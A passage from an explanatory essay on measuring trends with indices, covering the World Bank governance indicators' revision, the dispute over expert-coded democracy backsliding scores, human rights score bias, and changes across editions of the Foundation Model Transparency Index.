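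Index makers can reduce ceiling effects by extending the scale or replacing indicators that most companies already satisfy, though replacing indicators changes what the index measures.

### Scores that compare cases only with one another

Many indices convert each year's scores into standard units:

z = (score − that year's average) / that year's standard deviation

Suppose three companies score 40, 50 and 60, which gives standardised scores of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. If all three then improve by 10 points, the average also rises by 10, so the standardised scores do not change. If they improve by 20, 5 and 10 points instead, the middle company's standardised score drops from 0 to −1.07, even though its raw score rose. Ranks behave similarly, because a company can move up only if another moves down.

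This method would hide a deterioration shared by all three companies as completely as a shared improvement, so it isn't biased towards bad news as such. But when most companies are improving, the slower improvers appear to be deteriorating, and when most are getting worse, those that deteriorate slowly appear to be improving.

The Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the World Bank has published since 1999, worked this way until recently. They rate more than 200 countries and territories on six dimensions, including the rule of law and control of corruption, and combine surveys and expert assessments from 35 sources. The statistical model behind them treats each source as an imperfect signal of the true quality of governance:

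y = α + β × (g + ε)

Here y is a source's score for a country in a given year, g is the country's true quality of governance, and ε is the source's error. The numbers α and β convert g into the source's units. In the old version, the World Bank re-estimated α and β every year and fixed the worldwide average of g at zero. If a source raised its scores for all countries, the rise was treated as a change in the source's units, so α went up and g stayed the same.

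In the World Bank's 2024 methodology paper, Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledged that governance could in principle improve or deteriorate in every country without the indicators showing it. They argued that this hadn't mattered in practice. When they relaxed the assumption that worldwide averages stay constant and estimated those averages from sources with global coverage, they found little evidence of a trend in any dimension, so relative changes could reasonably be read as absolute ones. They added that some of the sources might themselves rate countries relative to one another, in which case this check could also miss a worldwide change.

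The World Bank changed the model in December 2025. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that α and β now stay fixed for each source across all years, while the worldwide average can move from year to year. Only its average over 1996 to 2024 has to be zero. If every source raises every country's score by the equivalent of d, estimates from the old model don't change, while those from the new model all rise by d.

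The revision also replaced percentile ranks with a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 0 represents an imaginary country with the worst possible score from every source with global coverage, and 100 represents one with the best. Because these endpoints are fixed, one country's progress no longer lowers another's score. The scale also leaves room for the best-rated countries to rise and the worst-rated to fall. In 2024, even the upper confidence limits of the best-rated countries were below 100 on three dimensions, and the lower limits of the worst-rated countries were above zero on five.

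The World Bank recalculated the whole series back to 1996 with the new method. It also changed some of the sources and indicators, and it warns users that the values may differ from those they downloaded earlier. Joining an old download to a new one could therefore show a rise or fall that never happened. The World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026) states that the scores now run through 2025.

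In the new series, an average of about 7% of countries per dimension had a statistically significant improvement between 2004 and 2024, and about 6% had a significant decline, across the six dimensions. Declines were most common in voice and accountability, which covers elections and the media, at around 12% of countries. They were least common in government effectiveness, at roughly 0.5%.

Jiang and colleagues also find a significant worldwide improvement in regulatory quality and government effectiveness since 1996. The old indicators could not have shown either improvement, because their worldwide average was always zero. Regulatory quality is the only dimension in which the new model changed the 2023 estimates more than the changes in sources and indicators did. This suggests that the old method hid some real improvement, although Kaufmann and Kraay had found no clear trend a year earlier.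 The different sets of sources and indicators may explain part of the disagreement.

Because the revision fixes α, the worldwide average now rises if a source's experts become more generous towards all countries, whereas the old model would have absorbed the change. The confidence intervals for the worldwide averages don't cover this possibility, since the World Bank calculates them by repeatedly leaving out a random tenth of countries, and a shift in standards affects the remaining countries just as much. The new model assumes that any worldwide trend reflects real change in the countries, where the old one attributed it to the sources, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine which is right.

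### Choosing a rule

An index can combine aggregation rules, as UNDP does with arithmetic and geometric means. The figures in the table are for two indicators that start at 50, one of which moves by 10.

| Rule | Directional behaviour | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | +5 or −5 | Areas that can make up for one another |
| Geometric mean | +4.77 or −5.28, and more uneven at low scores | Areas where strength in one should not cancel weakness in another |
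| Minimum | 0 or −10 in a tie, but even when one indicator is far below the other | Systems that fail at their weakest part |
| Running maximum of risk | Shows only deterioration | Historical records, or models that nobody can withdraw |
| Maximum risk over models in use | Can rise or fall, but in a tie reacts only to deterioration | The worst risk that users currently face |
| Average of yearly percentage changes | Drifts upwards when an indicator rises and falls back | Growth in a single year |
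| Scale with a ceiling or floor | Shows less improvement near the top and less deterioration near the bottom | Quantities for which changes beyond the limit don't matter |
| Yes/no indicator | Can move only away from its current value | Requirements that a company either meets or doesn't |
| Letter grade | Hides changes within a grade, and the lowest grade can only rise | A quick summary next to the full score |
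| Rank or yearly standardised score | Hides any change that all cases share, in both directions | Comparing cases within one year |

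## Expert coders and the dispute over democratic backsliding

Expert scores can trend downward because conditions are worsening or because experts are scoring more harshly, and no aggregation rule can separate the two. Political scientists have studied this problem closely in a dispute about democratic backsliding, a decline in the quality of democracy that elected governments usually bring about gradually. The problem affects any index that relies on coders, including the scorecards for AI companies.

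Most of the disputed scores come from two organisations. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts to rate specific aspects of a country, such as media censorship, on scales with a few defined steps. Five to ten experts usually answer each question, and V-Dem combines their ratings with factual data into indices from 0 to 1. The index that matters most here measures electoral democracy. At Freedom House, a US organisation that promotes political rights and civil liberties, analysts propose scores from 0 to 4 on 25 indicators, and staff and outside advisers then review those scores.

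### Little and Meng's argument

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) argue that scholars lack good evidence for a major global decline. They reason that expert-coded indices show a decline over the past decade, indicators that need little judgement do not, and a change in coders' bias explains at least part of the difference. They don't deny that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, have become less democratic, but they think the burden of proof lies with those who claim a major global decline.

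Even in the expert-coded indices, the decline is smaller than headlines suggest. V-Dem's 2023 report stated that democracy for the average global citizen had fallen back to its 1986 level, but that figure weights countries by population, so India heavily influences it. Across 167 countries weighted equally, V-Dem's average fell from 0.531 in 2012 to 0.494 in 2022 (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, 2024). Polity, an older index, shows no decline in Little and Meng's analysis, but its data end in 2018.

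For the comparison, Little and Meng looked for objective indicators, meaning ones that qualified experts with the same information would agree on. They used data from 1980 to 2021 where available. Their main indicator is whether incumbents lose elections, because leaders who ban opponents or take control of the media usually do so to stay in power.

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Incumbent party loses the election | More frequent from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
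| Winners' share of votes and seats | Falling over most of the period |
| Multiparty competition, on a scale from 0 to 1 | From about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Serious violations, such as suspended elections | Rare, and stable for 20 years |
| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000 to 2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, no clear trend |
| Journalists in jail for their work | Rising since about 2000 |
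| Journalists murdered for their work | Falling since about 2008 |

Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into a summary index, which continued to rise slowly after 2000 while the expert-coded indices declined modestly. Weighted by population, the index fell from about 2018, but this decline depends heavily on India and China. They also checked whether gains in autocracies were hiding losses in democracies, and found a flat trend in both groups over the past 20 years. Large changes in either direction have become rarer than in earlier decades.

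To explain the gap, they propose time-varying coder bias, a systematic error that grows or shrinks over the years. In their model, all coders receive a common shock to the information they use, such as heavier reporting on backsliding. If S is the average score, D the true level of democracy and b the shared bias, then

change in S = change in D + change in b

V-Dem's statistical model corrects for coders who are always harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that each coder's standards stay the same over time. A growing bias toward harsher scores therefore looks exactly like a real decline in democracy.

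Little and Meng suggest several reasons why b may have changed. Mobile phones and social media make undemocratic acts easier to detect and publicise, so coders may see more of them even if leaders commit no more than before. Coders may also have raised their standards, or may want to find abroad the same problems that worry them at home, especially in the United States. As evidence, Little and Meng show that reports of backsliding events rose from 2000 to a peak in 2019, and that academic use of the terms "democratic backsliding" and "democratic erosion" grew steeply. This evidence is weak because reports and research would also increase if backsliding itself did. V-Dem's scores had also started to worsen before much of the academic interest appeared.

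The rival explanation is that leaders now undermine democracy in subtler ways, which experts notice but election statistics miss. Little and Meng offer two objections. If leaders became subtler because the penalty for blatant violations has risen, they should also commit fewer violations overall. If they became subtler because they have become more skilful, they should win more elections and by larger margins, but they haven't. Little and Meng accept that methods have changed. Executive takeovers, as opposed to military coups, made up about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and, more recently, about 90%.

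Little and Meng acknowledge a gap in the objection about winning. Incumbents may have lost support by governing worse in recent years, then made up for it with manipulation. Their rate of defeat would stay the same while democracy deteriorated. Little and Meng know of no evidence that this has happened.

### What election results can miss

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include the director of the V-Dem Institute, reply in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that elections are a poor place to look for recent backsliding. Their reason is that elected leaders tend to weaken the courts, the press and civil society while continuing to hold elections. Among countries whose V-Dem score fell significantly, the indicators for censorship and the repression of civil society were among the most likely to decline, while those for vote buying and election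 management were the least likely.

Many of Little and Meng's indicators also set a low bar for the top score. A country gets the top score for legislative competition once several parties win seats and the largest has less than 75% of them. A government can do much damage before that score falls, so the ceiling hides deterioration as well as improvement. On the summary index, China scored the maximum of 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. The index had data on China for only four indicators, all with low bars, and China's score fell only when it removed presidential term limits in 2018. Turkey received its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup.

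Replying to their critics in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng stress that they built the index only to summarise global trends and that nobody should use it to score individual countries. This is a fair answer to the example of China, since a constant error doesn't affect a trend.

Missing data are a more serious problem. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing for 43% of country-years, and Knutsen and colleagues find that such gaps tend to coincide with a decline in V-Dem's score. The objective averages may therefore leave out some of the worst cases and understate a deterioration. But this check relies on V-Dem's scores being accurate, which is the point in dispute.

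*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia, 2024), by Freedom House's research director for strategy and design, gives the organisation's reply. Its election scores have also remained mostly stable since 2005, which agrees with Little and Meng. The decline in its scores comes mainly from civil liberties, above all freedom of expression. Counts of attacks on journalists can miss this decline. In Russia, 31 journalists were killed before 2010 and only six afterwards, yet independent media now operate only from abroad. In Nicaragua, two journalists have been murdered since 1993 and two were in prison when Gorokhovskaia wrote, but the government oversaw the closure of 20 news outlets in 2021 alone and also seized newspapers' ink and paper.

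Little and Meng accept that broader measures show a larger decline, but they ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer. Gorokhovskaia thinks attacks on rights matter even when they fail to keep a leader in office, and cites the violence in Brazil after Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election. The two sides are therefore partly measuring different things. Free expression can decline while election results stay stable, and stable results can't show that experts have rated free expression by the same standard throughout.

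Objective data need some judgement too. In the dataset behind several of Little and Meng's election indicators, two coders agreed in 83% of the cases that the dataset's makers checked, but in only 58% for the indicator with the least agreement. Such data can also become misleading over time. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a fraud test that looks for suspicious digit patterns in official results. Once researchers had published the method, officials could avoid detection by randomising the digits.

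Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, thinks the dispute rests on too narrow an idea of objectivity. People can be objective by being detached, methods by being reliable, and descriptions by being accurate. Little and Meng worry about whether coders are detached, and V-Dem responds with better methods, but neither detached coders nor better methods guarantee that a measure describes democracy accurately.

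Crasnow instead proposes "coherence objectivity", which means that a measure is objective to the extent that it fits with theory, other findings and the uses people make of it. Scientists could not check their first thermometers against an independently known true temperature, so they improved instruments and theory together. Similarly, researchers have found that democracies do not go to war with each other, so if a new measure of democracy implied that they often did, its makers would have to explain why.

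Crasnow says this neither vindicates V-Dem nor shows whether democracy is eroding. It probably couldn't settle the argument about trends anyway, because generalisations of this kind would still hold if coders' standards shifted by a few hundredths of the scale.

### Scores predicted from observable facts

Weitzel and colleagues estimated what scores countries would receive today under the old standards. They used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each index from 26 observable facts, such as vote shares and changes of government. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when talk of backsliding could not yet have influenced coders, and then had it predict the scores for later years. If coders have become stricter since, the actual scores should fall below the predicted ones.

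| Year | V-Dem, actual | V-Dem, predicted | Freedom House, actual | Freedom House, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

V-Dem's average fell by 0.027 between 2017 and 2022, while the average predicted from observable facts fell by 0.011, about two fifths as much. Between 2012 and 2017 the two averages moved in opposite directions. The differences are small, though, and the margins of error around the predictions contain almost all of V-Dem's actual values. For Polity, the predictions follow the actual scores closely until the data end.

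Freedom House is the clear exception. Its average fell by 0.060 between 2005 and 2022, while the prediction rose by 0.034. Weitzel and colleagues suspect a change in procedure. Around its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded some questions and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23, and it has kept adding more since. The researchers conclude that its index is probably not reliable for measuring change over time, though the newer scores may be better than the older ones.

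A model trained mostly on years of progress might fail to detect a decline. To check this, the researchers trained it on earlier periods when democracy was rising strongly, then had it predict the following years. It reproduced the downturns that V-Dem and Polity record between the world wars and in the 1970s, so the method can register a large deterioration. It may register a subtle one late, because most of the 26 facts concern elections. If a government closes an opposition newspaper, the prediction changes only once the closure affects an election result.

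The method tests whether an index is consistent over time, but it can't show which standard was right. When actual scores fall below the predictions, coders may have become stricter, or governments may be doing harm that the 26 facts don't capture. For V-Dem, the predicted scores are noticeably higher than the experts' scores for Hungary, India and Turkey, among others. Uncaptured harm is a plausible explanation in these countries, and a bias shared by all coders would have lowered other countries' scores just as much.

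Weitzel and colleagues conclude that "stasis" describes the recent global record better than backsliding, though they also report a slight but real downturn since 2018. Little and Meng object to calling the downturn evidence of backsliding, because it is well within the margin of error.

### Whether coders have become more pessimistic

Knutsen and colleagues searched V-Dem's data for signs of what they call "bad-vibes bias". They reasoned that general pessimism among coders should lower scores fairly evenly across the world. But between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries had a statistically significant decline in electoral democracy. Another 11 had a significant improvement, and more than 100 had no significant change.

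These counts don't rule out a bias shared by the coders. Suppose that the true changes in 175 countries are normally distributed around zero, and that a change counts as significant if it exceeds 1.22 standard deviations in either direction. About 20 countries would then show a significant improvement and about 20 a significant decline. If all coders became stricter by 0.3 standard deviations, the same countries would show about 11 significant improvements and 31 significant declines, almost exactly the pattern in V-Dem's data. Most countries would still show no significant change.

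V-Dem lets experts revise the scores they gave in earlier years, so another test for growing pessimism is whether they have lowered those scores. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 versions of the data for 23 indicators. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed any scores, and those who did had not systematically lowered them. This counts against the idea that coders now judge the past more harshly. But most experts may never return to old ratings, and an expert who applies a stricter standard only to new years would have nothing to revise.

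The researchers also expected a common bias to make countries' scores move together, but they found that yearly changes vary at least as much between countries as they did historically. This test could easily miss the bias that Little and Meng describe, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't alter the spread of the changes. It would lower the average yearly change, but V-Dem's entire decline from 2012 to 2022 averages less than 0.004 a year.

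Other evidence comes from surveys of political scientists by Bright Line Watch, a group of academics who monitor American democracy. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), most of whom belong to the group, admit that if concern about democracy biases experts, they may be part of the problem themselves. They found that experts who often answer the group's surveys are no more pessimistic than those who rarely do. In October 2022, experts who tweeted about American democracy at least once a week gave it an average of 66 points out of 100, compared with 68 from other experts on Twitter and 65 from experts who didn't use Twitter.

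In 2023, the group asked 544 experts whether they had ever coded for V-Dem, and 44 said they had. Experts V-Dem had invited to code gave higher democracy ratings than other experts for 12 of 13 countries. Those willing to code gave higher ratings than those unwilling for all 13. V-Dem therefore doesn't seem to attract unusually pessimistic experts.

The group also surveys the American public, which consistently rates the country's democracy about 10 points lower than the experts do. The gap was widest in 2023, so experts have not become more pessimistic relative to the public. However, news coverage could have made both groups more pessimistic. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons might miss a shift that affected the whole profession.

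Little and Meng welcome these studies, but point out that none of them directly tests the bias they proposed. They are right, though the difficulty of testing for it is also a weakness of their hypothesis. If every coder becomes stricter by the same amount, comparing coders will never reveal it. A test would need cases known not to have changed, or a measure that doesn't depend on coders.

The disputed quantity is also very small. Little and Meng estimate that if coders wrongly lowered the scores of 10 of the world's 200 countries by a fifth of the scale, the global average would fall by only 0.01. A bias too small to matter for any single country can therefore account for much of the global trend.

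### A survey and experiment with V-Dem's experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They added a short voluntary survey to V-Dem's 2024 coding round, and 334 experts completed it, about 20% of those eligible. The experts rated how democracy had changed over the past decade, both worldwide and in the country they knew best. The researchers converted the five possible answers to a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), with 0.5 meaning no change.

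Of the experts surveyed, 88% thought global democracy had declined over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next. Their average answer was 0.18 for the world but 0.33 for their own country. Experts may therefore think things are worse elsewhere than in the places they know, although those who give large countries more weight could reasonably answer this way.

Experts' views of the world and of their own country were also correlated. Experts who saw a substantial global increase rated the trend in their own country 0.44 higher than those who saw a substantial global decline. Among experts on the same country who worked on the same V-Dem questionnaires, the difference was 0.35. The correlation could mean that pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own country, or that experts generalise from the country they know best.

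To separate these possibilities, the researchers randomized the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question on global democracy first, so that it would be on their minds when they rated their own country, and the rest rated their own country first. All of them also rated the trend in their country's restaurants, so the researchers could check whether pessimism about democracy affected ratings of an unrelated subject.

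| Trend in the expert's own country | Country questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The difference is statistically significant for restaurants but not for democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that thinking about global democracy can make experts gloomier about other subjects, but not about the one they know well. The data support this only weakly, because the two effects differ by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so chance could explain the gap.

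A question-order experiment can test whether reminding experts of global trends changes their answers a minute later. This experiment makes a large effect unlikely, since a survey of this size would have had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10. It would have had only a 34% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

The experiment can't show how years of reading about backsliding have affected experts' standards, because both groups had read the same news before the survey. The reminder gave them no new information. Marquardt and colleagues acknowledge that the reminder may have been weak, and credit Meng with raising the concern. The survey also asked for immediate reactions, whereas V-Dem defines each step of the scale in its coding questions and gives experts more time to think.

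The researchers therefore also looked at the scores the experts had given. They calculated how much each expert's ratings of their country had risen or fallen between about 2012 and 2023, on a scale from −1 to 1, and compared experts on the same country. For the indicators in V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which adds checks on government and civil liberties to elections, the change was 0.16 higher among experts with the most optimistic view of the country than among those with the most pessimistic. The gap was 0.09 for views of the past global trend and 0.05 for expectations about the future. Experts thus seem to rely more on what they know about the country than on their view of the world.

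Marquardt and colleagues then simulated different groups of experts. A group as pessimistic about the global past as the real experts produced a median change of −0.03, and an equally optimistic group produced +0.04. Differences between countries and between indicators were much larger, so the researchers conclude that global pessimism plays at most a minor role in coding.

This is reassuring for anyone who studies a single country, but less so for the global average, because an effect that is small on V-Dem's scale can still be as large as the disputed trend. The surveyed experts' answer about the world was on average 0.32 below neutral. Multiplying this by 0.09 gives almost 0.03, which is also the average decline in these experts' liberal democracy ratings. If pessimism about the world caused the whole correlation, it could account for all of that decline. It probably causes only part of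 the correlation, since experts who see their own country deteriorate may become more pessimistic about the world.

Researchers who work with V-Dem's data wrote the study, and V-Dem published it as a working paper. Several of the researchers helped build the project, so they have an interest in the result. But they registered their main analyses in advance and received comments on the design from Little and Meng, which makes it less likely that they chose the analysis to suit the conclusion. The registered plan did not include the simulations.

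### Whether coders credit recoveries less readily

All these studies are about whether coders have become more pessimistic. People often confuse this with the claim that coders recognize a recovery less readily than a decline of the same size. That directional asymmetry would lower the scores of countries that have recovered but not of those that never changed.

This kind of reluctance does not necessarily produce a continuing global decline. Suppose a coder lowers a country's score after two bad years but raises it only after four good ones. If the country alternates between ten bad years and ten good ones, it will have the low score for 12 years out of every 20 instead of 10. Its average score will be too low, but by the same amount in every cycle.

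The global average would keep falling only if more countries entered such cycles, or if coders never restored all the points they had deducted. Little and Meng found that large changes have become rarer, which makes the first possibility less likely.

The formal rules of the democracy indices treat gains and losses alike. Knutsen and colleagues used the same significance test for both. V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation data, which identify periods of sustained change towards or away from democracy, also use symmetric thresholds. But these rules apply to scores that coders have already given, so they can't correct for coders who move a score less for a recovery than for a decline.

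Freedom House's rule is a stronger safeguard because it applies to the coders' own decisions. Its analysts can raise or lower a score only if they can point to an event or to the end of a gradual change. The change must have happened, not just been proposed or promised, and they need evidence of its effect. A recovery may still take longer to meet these conditions, because a government can close a newspaper in a day, while a new one may need years to build up a staff and readers. A later rise in the score would then be accurate, since press freedom itself had recovered slowly.

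Counts of gains and losses, such as V-Dem's 11 and 32, can't settle the dispute unless researchers also know how many countries really improved. Individual recoveries would make a better test. In 2023, Polish voters removed a governing party that had spent eight years weakening the courts' independence. Researchers could compare how far and how fast experts lowered Poland's scores after 2015 with how far and how fast they raised them after 2023. If the rise were smaller, researchers would still need separate evidence of how much the country had recovered, since the new government could not undo all the changes to the courts at once.

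The main reason to suspect coders of such reluctance comes from psychology. In ten studies, O'Brien and Klein (2017) found that people need less evidence to conclude that something has lastingly worsened than that it has lastingly improved. Participants took a few bad grades or bad games as a real decline, but dismissed matching good ones as flukes. They found the same graphs of economic and health data more meaningful when the researchers presented the change as a decline. They were also more willing to bet money that bad luck would continue than that good luck would. *When Small Signs of Change Add Up*, a later review of research on when people conclude that something has changed, also reports an asymmetry.

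A common method in this field is to show people information piece by piece until they feel they have seen enough to recognise a pattern. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) describes seven studies, with over 2,000 participants, that adapt this method. People made up their minds sooner than others predicted they would. Coders may therefore sincerely intend to wait for solid evidence and still judge earlier than they expect. If they also need less evidence for a decline than for an improvement, they would lower a score sooner than they would raise it.

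Governments may find it especially hard to get credit for partial recoveries. In the 14 experiments in *Losing Sight of Piecemeal Progress*, 10,556 adults judged people or organisations that were trying to correct bad behaviour. Participants tended to dismiss real improvements that fell short of complete reform as "all the same", and believed that anyone who stopped short wasn't serious about changing. A coder who reasoned this way might give a government that had restored half of the courts' independence the same score as one that had restored none.

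How far these results apply to expert coders is uncertain. V-Dem's experts know their countries well and choose between defined categories, and the project combines several ratings for each question. These features may reduce the effect, but a partial recovery can be too small to reach the next category and so leave the score unchanged. The experiments on bad grades and bad luck measured when people first accept that something has changed. They are evidence that coders may credit a recovery late, but not that coders would withhold credit once the recovery has lasted.

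## Standards and indicators that change between editions

If an index's makers or coders raise their standards for a given score, they can hide a real improvement as easily as they can create a false decline. Little and Meng suspected a false decline in democracy scores. By then, human rights scholars had been arguing for a decade about whether their scores had stayed flat while governments became less brutal.

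### Human rights scores and stricter monitors

That argument centres on two sets of scores. The Political Terror Scale rates state violence in each country from 1 to 5, and the CIRI dataset rates torture, political imprisonment, disappearances and unlawful killings separately. For both, coders assign scores based on yearly country reports from Amnesty International and the US State Department. The worldwide averages hardly improved after the late 1970s, even though more countries were holding elections and monitors were watching governments more closely.

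In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argues that governments improved while monitors became stricter by looking harder for abuse, looking in more places, and counting more kinds of acts as abuse. For example, an early report might deal mainly with killings and political prisoners, while a later one also covers police who beat ordinary criminal suspects. A coder who applies the same written rules to both reports will give the later government a worse score for the same conduct.

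Fariss corrects for this with a latent variable model, which treats a government's true respect for human rights as a hidden quantity and each published score as an imperfect sign of it. In simplified form, the probability that a country gets a score of k or lower, where higher is better, is:

P(score ≤ k) = L(α − β × θ)

Here θ is the country's true respect for human rights in that year, β is how closely the score follows θ, and α is the threshold a country must pass to score above k. L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose β is 1 and both θ and α start at 0, so the country has a 50% chance of scoring k or below. If θ rises to 1, the chance falls to 27%. But if monitors also raise α to 1, the chance stays at 50%, and the scores don't reflect the improvement.

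The scores alone can't show whether α or θ has moved. Fariss therefore adds records of mass killings and executions, which researchers compile from many sources and correct as new evidence emerges. He assumes that the standard for these records hasn't changed, so he fixes their thresholds and lets the thresholds for the report-based scores vary from year to year. Because some thresholds are fixed, his model can show a worldwide trend, which the World Bank's old governance model could not.

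Average respect for human rights stays roughly flat when Fariss fixes all the thresholds, but improves from around 1980 onwards when he lets the report-based ones change over time. Earlier research had not found that countries that ratified the UN Convention against Torture treated people better, but in Fariss's corrected estimates, ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights.

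Clark and Sikkink (2013) describe a related problem they call information effects. Better information about abuses can make scores worse even if monitors apply the same standard. Suppose a government tortures 1,000 people in one year and monitors learn of 100 of them. Twenty years later, it tortures 500 people, but local activists and easier communication let monitors learn of 200. The coder sees twice as many reported victims even though torture has halved.

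In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), Cingranelli, who co-founded the CIRI dataset, and Filippov challenged the improvement shown in Fariss's corrected trend. They replaced all the scores for lesser and more common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, and Fariss's model still produced the same improvement. When they changed the model so that every indicator could have a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared.

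The result with random numbers follows from how the model works. If the thresholds for torture scores can move freely every year, those scores help to compare countries within a year but contribute almost nothing to the worldwide trend. Cingranelli and Filippov's test therefore shows that the trend depends almost entirely on the data on killings, but it doesn't reveal an error in the calculation. If governments now kill fewer people in massacres but torture as many as before, the model will treat the unchanged torture scores as a sign that monitors have become stricter.

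In his reply, *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) defends the view that mass killing belongs to the same underlying process of repression as torture and imprisonment, and criticises his opponents' alternative models on conceptual and empirical grounds. His original article had shown that a model with moving thresholds predicts the observed scores better than one with fixed thresholds, which supports his claim that the relationship between killings and report-based scores has changed. But a shift from killing to less visible abuse would also change that relationship, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

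Haschke and Arnon (2020), in *What Bias?*, doubted that changing standards and information effects had distorted the scores. Haschke helps to produce the Political Terror Scale, so he knows the coding well but also has an interest in the answer. The two researchers partly revised that view in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs* (2023), written with Park. They used software to analyse the language of the reports and found substantial evidence that the scores were biased over time. But an experiment gave no sign that the coders had become stricter, so the researchers attributed the bias to the way monitors gather and report information.

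This division matters for any index built on other people's documents. Training coders or checking their agreement would not have solved the problem, because the standard had changed before the coders started reading.

### Wider categories for rarer problems

Psychologists have found one reason why a standard might rise as things improve. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Neither warning them in advance nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this.

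The researchers found the same pattern with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants judged research proposals as an ethics board would. When unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject proposals they would earlier have considered harmless.

A coder who did the same would give a company or government too little credit for improving. However, the effect also works in reverse. When blue dots became more common in one of the studies, participants narrowed their idea of blue. A coder who reacted this way to a growing problem would come to accept conduct that once seemed serious. The index would then understate both improvement and deterioration, so it would have low responsiveness in general rather than a directional asymmetry.

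The task also differs from professional coding. Participants made hundreds of quick judgements in one sitting, with no written definition of blue and no second coder, whereas professional coders have criteria and can look up earlier cases. Some coding questions also require little judgement, such as whether a company names the firm that supplies its computing power, while a criterion like "enough detail to be useful" requires a lot.

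People who search for rare targets can also make the opposite error and miss them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback helps explain the difference between the two errors. Participants who learned after each answer whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a rare target, while those without feedback widened the category. Coders of AI scorecards seldom learn whether a score was right, so they are more like the participants without feedback. Their categories could plausibly widen unnoticed, but nobody can estimate by how much from experiments with dots.

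### The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

AI indices are only a few years old, so their coders' standards have had less time to drift. But the makers of an index sometimes rewrite its indicators, which can change the standard more in one edition than coder drift might in ten. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-documented case. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, and its makers changed the method both times.

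For the first edition, the team searched public sources for information on ten companies and scored each company on 100 yes/no indicators worth one point each. Even the top scores were poor, ranging from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the second edition, kept all 100 indicators and the standard for each. However, the researchers asked companies to submit a report on every indicator instead of searching for the information themselves, as they had before. Companies could use the report to publish information they had never disclosed. Fourteen companies took part. On average they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

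Most of the 21-point rise therefore came from information that companies released because the team asked for it. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for the same model on the same indicators as six months earlier, and published its first description of that model during the process. OpenAI, also scored on the same model, gained one point.

Whether this counts as a real improvement depends on what the index should measure. Outsiders learned more, including how much carbon two companies had emitted in training their models, so transparency in the ordinary sense increased. But if the index is meant to show how open companies are without prompting, the new procedure made them look more open than they were. Scores on data labour, the human work of creating training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies said they did not use outside workers. Excluding those companies, the figure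 was 36%.

Some conditions of the second edition also favoured companies. Each company chose which of its models the team would score and, as Bommasani and colleagues recognised, could have picked the one it had documented best. They also described their scoring as generous, since they usually rounded up when a disclosure deserved half a point.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed much more in the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, derived 36 by rewording, splitting or merging older ones, and wrote 55 new ones. Five companies from the previous edition dropped out, and the team added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The team compiled the other six reports from public sources, using an AI agent to search for information they might have missed.

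The nine companies scored in both editions had very different results. The 2024 scores for a few of them follow from the published changes.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
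| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
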